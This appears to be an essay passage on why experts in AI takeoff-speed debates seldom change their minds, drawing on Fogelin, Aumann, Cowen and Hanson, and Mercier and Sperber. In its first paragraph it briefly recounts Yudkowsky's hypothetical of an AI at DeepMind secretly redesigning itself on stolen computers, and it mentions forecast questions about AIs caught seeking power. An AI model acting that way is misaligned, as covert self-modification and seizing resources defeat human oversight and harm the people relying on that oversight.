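Lewis objected to double crux on the grounds that people seldom hold a view for a single reason. Some people in the takeoff debates described their own views this way. In the LessWrong thread *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, a commenter from Yudkowsky's side explained that they had been slow to answer Christiano partly because "our views have a lot of pieces to articulate". When Yudkowsky did answer, in the log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he told a story in which an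 AI that helps with experiments at DeepMind ends up secretly redesigning itself on stolen computers. He warned readers not to treat it as the "lynchpin" of his worldview, because he had noticed that people looked for the smallest way events could depart from such a story and thought they had refuted him. He meant it only as one example of how a system with 95% of the technology could have far less than 95% of the effect, so refuting it would have barely weakened his case.

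The 2023 collaboration gives the best measurements. Answering its strongest question would remove about 5% of a typical disagreement. The two sides were also uncertain about different things. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AIs caught seeking power. In many cases, looking further into one group's uncertainties would not have persuaded the other.

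Participants weren't asked how they would respond to several of the events together, an omission that matters most if the evidence is spread across many events. Suppose ten independent events are each 1.3 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% would move to 24.5% after seeing one of them and to 78% after seeing all ten, because 1.3¹⁰ is about 13.8. The real events are presumably correlated, which would make their combined effect smaller, but it could still be many times larger than the effect of any one event.

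Searching for a single crux yields little because each view rests on many separate considerations. That doesn't explain why people keep their views, since such a view should change gradually as the considerations change one by one. The AI 2027 team's model changed this way when the team rebuilt it. Christiano also named one "load-bearing" assumption, about crowded fields, but the disagreement didn't narrow.

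### The same fact, read two ways

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees and that little time separates the two species. They disagreed about how strongly this supports fast takeoff, and an argument in Christiano's essay shows why these facts could not settle the matter.

Christiano explained the leap in human evolution by saying that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for usefulness. Let s be the probability that someone who expects smooth AI progress would have assigned to this explanation before thinking about chimpanzees. If the explanation is true, the leap is unsurprising even if AI improves smoothly. The probability of the leap on the smooth view is therefore at least about s, so the leap can favour the abrupt view by a factor of at most about 1/s. Christiano wrote that the explanation's prior probability "upper bounds the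 possible update about the nature of intelligence".

If s is 50%, the leap can at most double the odds of abrupt progress, which is one bit of evidence. If s is 5%, it can multiply them by up to 20, which is about 4.3 bits. No fact about chimpanzees can settle which value of s two people should use.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's story was an argument from ignorance. He wanted Christiano to say which curve relates investment in brains to their abilities, and how it would look with human engineers in charge. He also thought history could always be made to look smooth afterwards, because after any fast takeoff somebody could find earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. If he is right, people might disagree about what kind of takeoff it had been even after it was over.

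The philosopher Robert Fogelin described disputes of this type in 1985 in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (reprinted as Fogelin, 2005). In a normal argument, as he defines it, people share many beliefs and preferences that nobody mentions, along with procedures for settling what they dispute. Two people arguing about whether to buy the fish or the ice cream last both want the ice cream frozen. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples can look it up, and both trust the record book. A disagreement is deep when it comes from a clash between "framework propositions", the underlying principles that people normally leave in the background. People on either side can be unbiased, consistent and careful, and agree on every relevant fact. Opponents on abortion, for example, may agree about when a heartbeat begins and when a fetus could survive outside the womb, and still disagree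 about whether it is a person.

Eli Tyre defended double crux as a search for unstated assumptions, hoping that people could bring hidden principles into the open and discuss them directly. Fogelin thought that trying to bring such principles into the open would disappoint, because people who look for them find a whole system of beliefs, examples and habits of thought that support one another. At that point, in his view, reasons run out and only persuasion is left.

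Fogelin doesn't mention Aumann, but his account implies that the common prior fails in how people read evidence. A prior includes both a starting probability for fast takeoff and how probable each piece of evidence would be on each view. Yudkowsky and Christiano differed on the second when they discussed chimpanzees. People who start with different probabilities but read evidence alike will eventually agree. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo put AGI by 2027 at 50% and Erdil at 6%, about four bits of evidence apart. Evidence that multiplied both men's odds by 141 would bring Erdil to 90% and Kokotajlo to 99%. People who read evidence differently may not converge, and may move further apart as it comes in. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) describe it as common for people to draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence and become polarised, and for the disagreement to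 persist even when they know about it.

Parts of the takeoff dispute are plainly not deep in Fogelin's sense. Yudkowsky and Christiano could check Go ratings against a record and Atari scores against something close to one, and they settled both questions in an evening or a few weeks. They had no such record for deciding whether AI should be compared to evolution or to the history of technology. The sceptics and the concerned group in 2023 also had no agreed way to choose between their starting points.

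Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two readings of Fogelin's pessimism. Epistemologists have mostly taken him to mean that framework principles are by nature beyond rational argument, an idea Richard Feldman rejected in his reply. Scholars of argumentation have taken him to mean that the two sides lack common ground. The second reading fits the takeoff debates badly, since Hanson, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra had read the same blogs, used the same probability theory and knew many of the same people. The first fits only at a few points, such as the choice of comparison, and even there people could give reasons. Yudkowsky's point about elephants and dinosaurs was an argument about which comparison to use, though there was too little evidence to settle it.

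### Predictions that agree until late

Yudkowsky and Christiano found in 2021 that they expected much the same of the next few years, and so did the AI 2027 and "normal technology" camps in 2025. If two views give every event before 2029 the same probability, no event before then can be evidence for one over the other, so both sides can be entirely open-minded and still disagree.

This explanation fits those two cases very well, but it doesn't fit the 2023 collaboration. Its participants disagreed sharply about the near future, but most of the answers would have changed their views very little. The explanation also doesn't fit Erdil and Kokotajlo, whose median forecasts for when AI would replace remote workers were decades apart.

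Even a good crux can take years to check, but the delay does not seem to be the main obstacle, because some answers have arrived. An answer can help only if both sides have already committed to what it would mean. AlphaGo Zero did not change Hanson's or Yudkowsky's position because neither had committed himself in advance, and only Christiano had said what a gold medal at the olympiad would imply for takeoff.

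### Honest disagreement

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) blame the people disagreeing. They call a disagreement honest when each person respects the other's abilities and states their own best estimate of the truth. They review extensions of Aumann's theorem and find that it still holds without most of its assumptions. People needn't be certain that they heard each other correctly, for instance, because a small chance of misunderstanding justifies only a small disagreement. They needn't be free of bias either, if part of each person treats the rest of their own mind as a source to be corrected. Long conversations aren't necessary. Cowen and Hanson cite Scott Aaronson's result that two ideal reasoners who exchange about a thousand bits have less than a 10% chance of still differing by more than 10%. A thousand bits is roughly 125 typed characters, though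 ideal reasoners would use them for their estimates, not for prose.

The common prior is the assumption that matters. Cowen and Hanson think ordinary priors differ in a self-serving way, because each person starts out believing that he reasons better than other people. Combined with accidents such as who explained a subject to you first, this produces endless disagreements. They object that such a prior depends on who you are. If John is more likely than Mary to be right, this should follow from facts such as training or eyesight, and it should be equally true from Mary's point of view. People exempt themselves from this standard but apply it to others, as when they complain about a manager who assigns himself the most important sales presentation. Cowen and Hanson call most disagreement dishonest because of this double standard, though they think it comes from self-deception rather than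 lying.

They also describe a test. If two people share a prior and each takes the other's opinion seriously, neither should be able to predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. The people in the takeoff debates could nearly always predict this, as Yudkowsky did with his hidden guess about Christiano's cost estimate.

Cowen and Hanson estimated how rare honest reasoners must be. If a fraction f of N people are honest truth-seekers who follow the theory, and each person has C long conversations with random others, about f²CN/2 pairs should have stopped disagreeing. With two billion people, a hundred conversations each and one honest reasoner in ten thousand, that makes 1,000 pairs. Cowen and Hanson knew of none, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships. They considered whether people kept disagreeing because they hadn't heard of the theory, but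 rejected this because those who had heard of it also kept disagreeing. Hanson himself became an example four years later, when he and Yudkowsky, whom the paper thanks for comments, argued for weeks without either reporting a change of mind.

Self-favouring priors would explain why most of the sceptics in 2023 would have ignored a change of mind by five alignment researchers. Cowen and Hanson expected people to choose whichever sign of reliability favours their own side. Superforecasters can point to their track record, and AI safety researchers to their knowledge of AI. But both are real reasons to trust someone, so an outsider can't tell from the choice alone whether a person is being self-serving. Kokotajlo's partial deference to Lifland and Greenblatt is an exception to this pattern.

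### Public positions and the cost of conceding

Cowen and Hanson note that people attach more shame to agreeing too easily than to disagreeing. Academics told them that trying to disagree less would feel dishonest, destroy their identity or risk paralysing self-doubt. A person known for one view of takeoff has more to lose by changing it, because that view may have brought them colleagues, funding and readers.

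A commenter on Rosenberg and colleagues' summary of the 2023 project applied this argument only to the concerned participants. If they are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses very little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. By that reasoning the concerned group should have been more stubborn, but it accounted for nearly all the movement, although some of its members attributed their shift to the news. Participants also hardly converged even though they argued on a private forum and appeared under aliases in the published report, so the audience can't be the main obstacle in that case.

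Some people changed their minds in public without apparent harm. Yudkowsky awarded Christiano a point over EfficientZero, Christiano called his first olympiad forecast a classic mistake, and Kokotajlo and Lifland publish revised dates every few months. Revising a view is probably easier in front of an audience that expects regular revisions than in a debate in front of voters.

Organisers also chose people because they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in 2023, and a dialogue between two people who gave the same estimate would probably not have been published. This selection explains why the gaps were so wide at the start, but it helps less to explain why they stayed wide. The 2022 tournament didn't select people for firm views on AI, and its two groups barely moved either.

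### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation that doesn't depend on vanity. In *Why do humans reason?*, they propose that reasoning evolved mainly to help people produce arguments that convince others and evaluate the arguments others give them. They expect people to be biased when they produce arguments, since someone who wants to convince you should look for points in their own favour, but much less biased when they judge arguments on a question where they only want the right answer.

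The clearest evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people get it right alone, compared with about 80% in groups that discuss it. Transcripts show that most people give up a wrong answer only after someone convinces them it is wrong. In some experiments, the group reaches an answer that no member had at the start.

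Discussion produces agreement when somebody can demonstrate the answer to a question. The takeoff debates contain several such questions, and people converged on most of them, often quickly. Examples are the size of EfficientZero's gain, DeepMind's lead over the Go trend and the wrong average in the AI 2027 team's code. Nobody could demonstrate in the same way whether chimpanzees are a good guide to AI.

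Mercier and Sperber expect much worse results when people already have an opinion and nobody can demonstrate the answer. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with nearly identical methods and opposite results, and each side thought the study that contradicted its view was the badly done one. Later research on political opinions found that the best-informed people polarised the most, because they could think of more objections. People who argue publicly about takeoff are exceptionally well informed. Mercier and Sperber also cite a finding by Philip Tetlock, who later helped run the 2023 collaboration, that political experts explain away their failed predictions.

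On this account, Aumann's theorem fails in practice because of how people use evidence. Someone who looks mainly for evidence that supports their view will find good arguments whether or not the view is true. A listener who knows this learns little from hearing three more arguments, because the speaker would have found three either way.

Mercier and Sperber's theory doesn't explain everything. They report that discussion often brings people who disagree closer together, but this didn't happen in most of the takeoff exchanges. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people now also use it for reflection and for decisions with real consequences. Lifland's revisions seem to fit Evans's description better, since some of them came from finding mistakes in his own team's model.

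Several formats weren't trying to change anyone's mind, so it would be unfair to fault them for not doing so. Habryka asked three people to compare timelines, and the 2025 statement listed what its signatories already agreed on. One reader of the 2021 logs pointed out that when Christiano joined in, he was describing his beliefs in order to find a bet and made few arguments for them. But the 2022 tournament paid people to share their most persuasive arguments for four months, and it produced less movement than the collaboration that only asked its participants to find the sources of their disagreement.

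### The case for holding firm

Many philosophers would not regard any of this as a failure. For about twenty years they have debated how you should respond when an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed and as good at reasoning as you, disagrees with you. Conciliationists say you should become much less confident, while defenders of the steadfast view say you may keep your belief with the same or only slightly less confidence.

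Machuca's *Disagreement* describes two arguments that defenders of holding firm can use. The first is that everyone has to reason from their own point of view, so some trust in yourself is unavoidable. The second is that you know more about your own situation than about your opponent's, for instance that you were sober, careful and thorough, and you may have had good reason for high confidence before you met them. If this is right, Ines could hear that Tom puts slow takeoff at 20% and reasonably stay near her 80%, whereas a strict conciliationist would have both of them move to about 50%.

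Machuca isn't convinced, because Tom can say all the same things about himself. Psychologists have found that people overestimate their own abilities and think others are more prone to bias than themselves. Machuca adds that we usually know very little about the quality of an opponent's evidence or how clearly they were thinking that day. He is a sceptic in the tradition of the ancient Pyrrhonists, who suspended judgment on disputes they had not been able to settle, and he thinks the prospects for resolving disagreements rationally are "rather dim". Suspending judgment about takeoff is hard, since a government or a laboratory has to act in the meantime and every choice favours one view or the other.

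A better argument for firmness is that it can help the group. Mercier and Sperber think it is efficient for each person to look hard for arguments on one side and leave others to test them. Cowen and Hanson similarly concede that scientists who are too optimistic about their own projects may work harder and so advance knowledge faster. If everyone in a debate about takeoff quickly moved to the average view, the group would lose this benefit.

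Convergence can also remove evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose that in 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano had compromised on the olympiad by averaging their odds, which gives about 11.4%. When AI won gold, Christiano would have scored half a bit better than he did and Yudkowsky half a bit worse. Their average score would have been the same, but the result would not have distinguished between them, whereas their differing forecasts made it slight evidence about whom to trust next time.

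### What readers took away

Machuca distinguishes three ways to resolve a disagreement. The two sides can reach a consensus, one side can rationally conclude what is true even if the other can't see it, or an onlooker can do so when neither side does. Participants in the takeoff debates have mostly been judged by whether they reached a consensus, but they published for onlookers.

The best evidence of how readers responded is thin. After the log in which Yudkowsky goes through Christiano's essay was published, a reader asked others to rate their position before and after reading it, on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). Among 35 answers, the average rose from 5.2 to 6.06, about a tenth of the scale, and the median rose from 5 to 7. The log contains hours of Yudkowsky's arguments and few of Christiano's. The respondents chose to answer, had finished a very long chat log, and probably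 gave their earlier rating from memory.

The person who ran the survey had expected polarisation, with the average staying roughly still or moving slightly towards Christiano. Commenters disagreed about what the shift meant. One thought that people predictably move towards whatever they have just read because they forget to allow for arguments they haven't heard. Another found some of Yudkowsky's arguments new and fairly good but had expected better. If careful, that reader would have found Yudkowsky's model more convincing after reading the log but become less confident in his conclusion overall. A third thought that Yudkowsky was avoiding bets. One reader had not moved at all because the log was so confusing that they still couldn't state Yudkowsky's model.

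The audience at the 2011 debate shifted slightly the other way, though fewer people voted the second time. Nobody asked either audience again a month later. Published debates have perhaps given onlookers a clear account of each side at most, and even that depends on the format. The raw logs lost some readers, and Astral Codex Ten's later summary may have served them better, though nobody has measured whether it did.

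### Where movement happened

The 2008 and 2021 debates could not have recorded changes in views on takeoff, because nobody gave probabilities before and after. The forecasting projects of 2022 and 2023 did ask for probabilities and found little change, so asking for them doesn't by itself shift people's views.

Participants' views changed more with time than through the exchanges. Cotra and Erdil changed their forecasts considerably in the year after their dialogue, and Lifland changed his by decades over several years, mostly because AI systems did things they hadn't expected. Most of the narrowing between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts came before the early versions of their joint model. All of them had to answer a question they had answered before, so they and everyone else could see how far events had departed from their old forecasts.

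Argument worked best when both sides could inspect the same thing. titotal and the AI 2027 team argued about a published model, and either side could check its equations and run its code. When titotal's criticism led the team to find a mistake, they agreed to fix it without first having to settle whether takeoff would be fast or which side reasoned better.

In that same exchange, the two sides converged on the part of the model that somebody could check, but ended up further apart on the superexponential curve, which concerns years with no data. Both results came from the same people working on the same model in the same few months.
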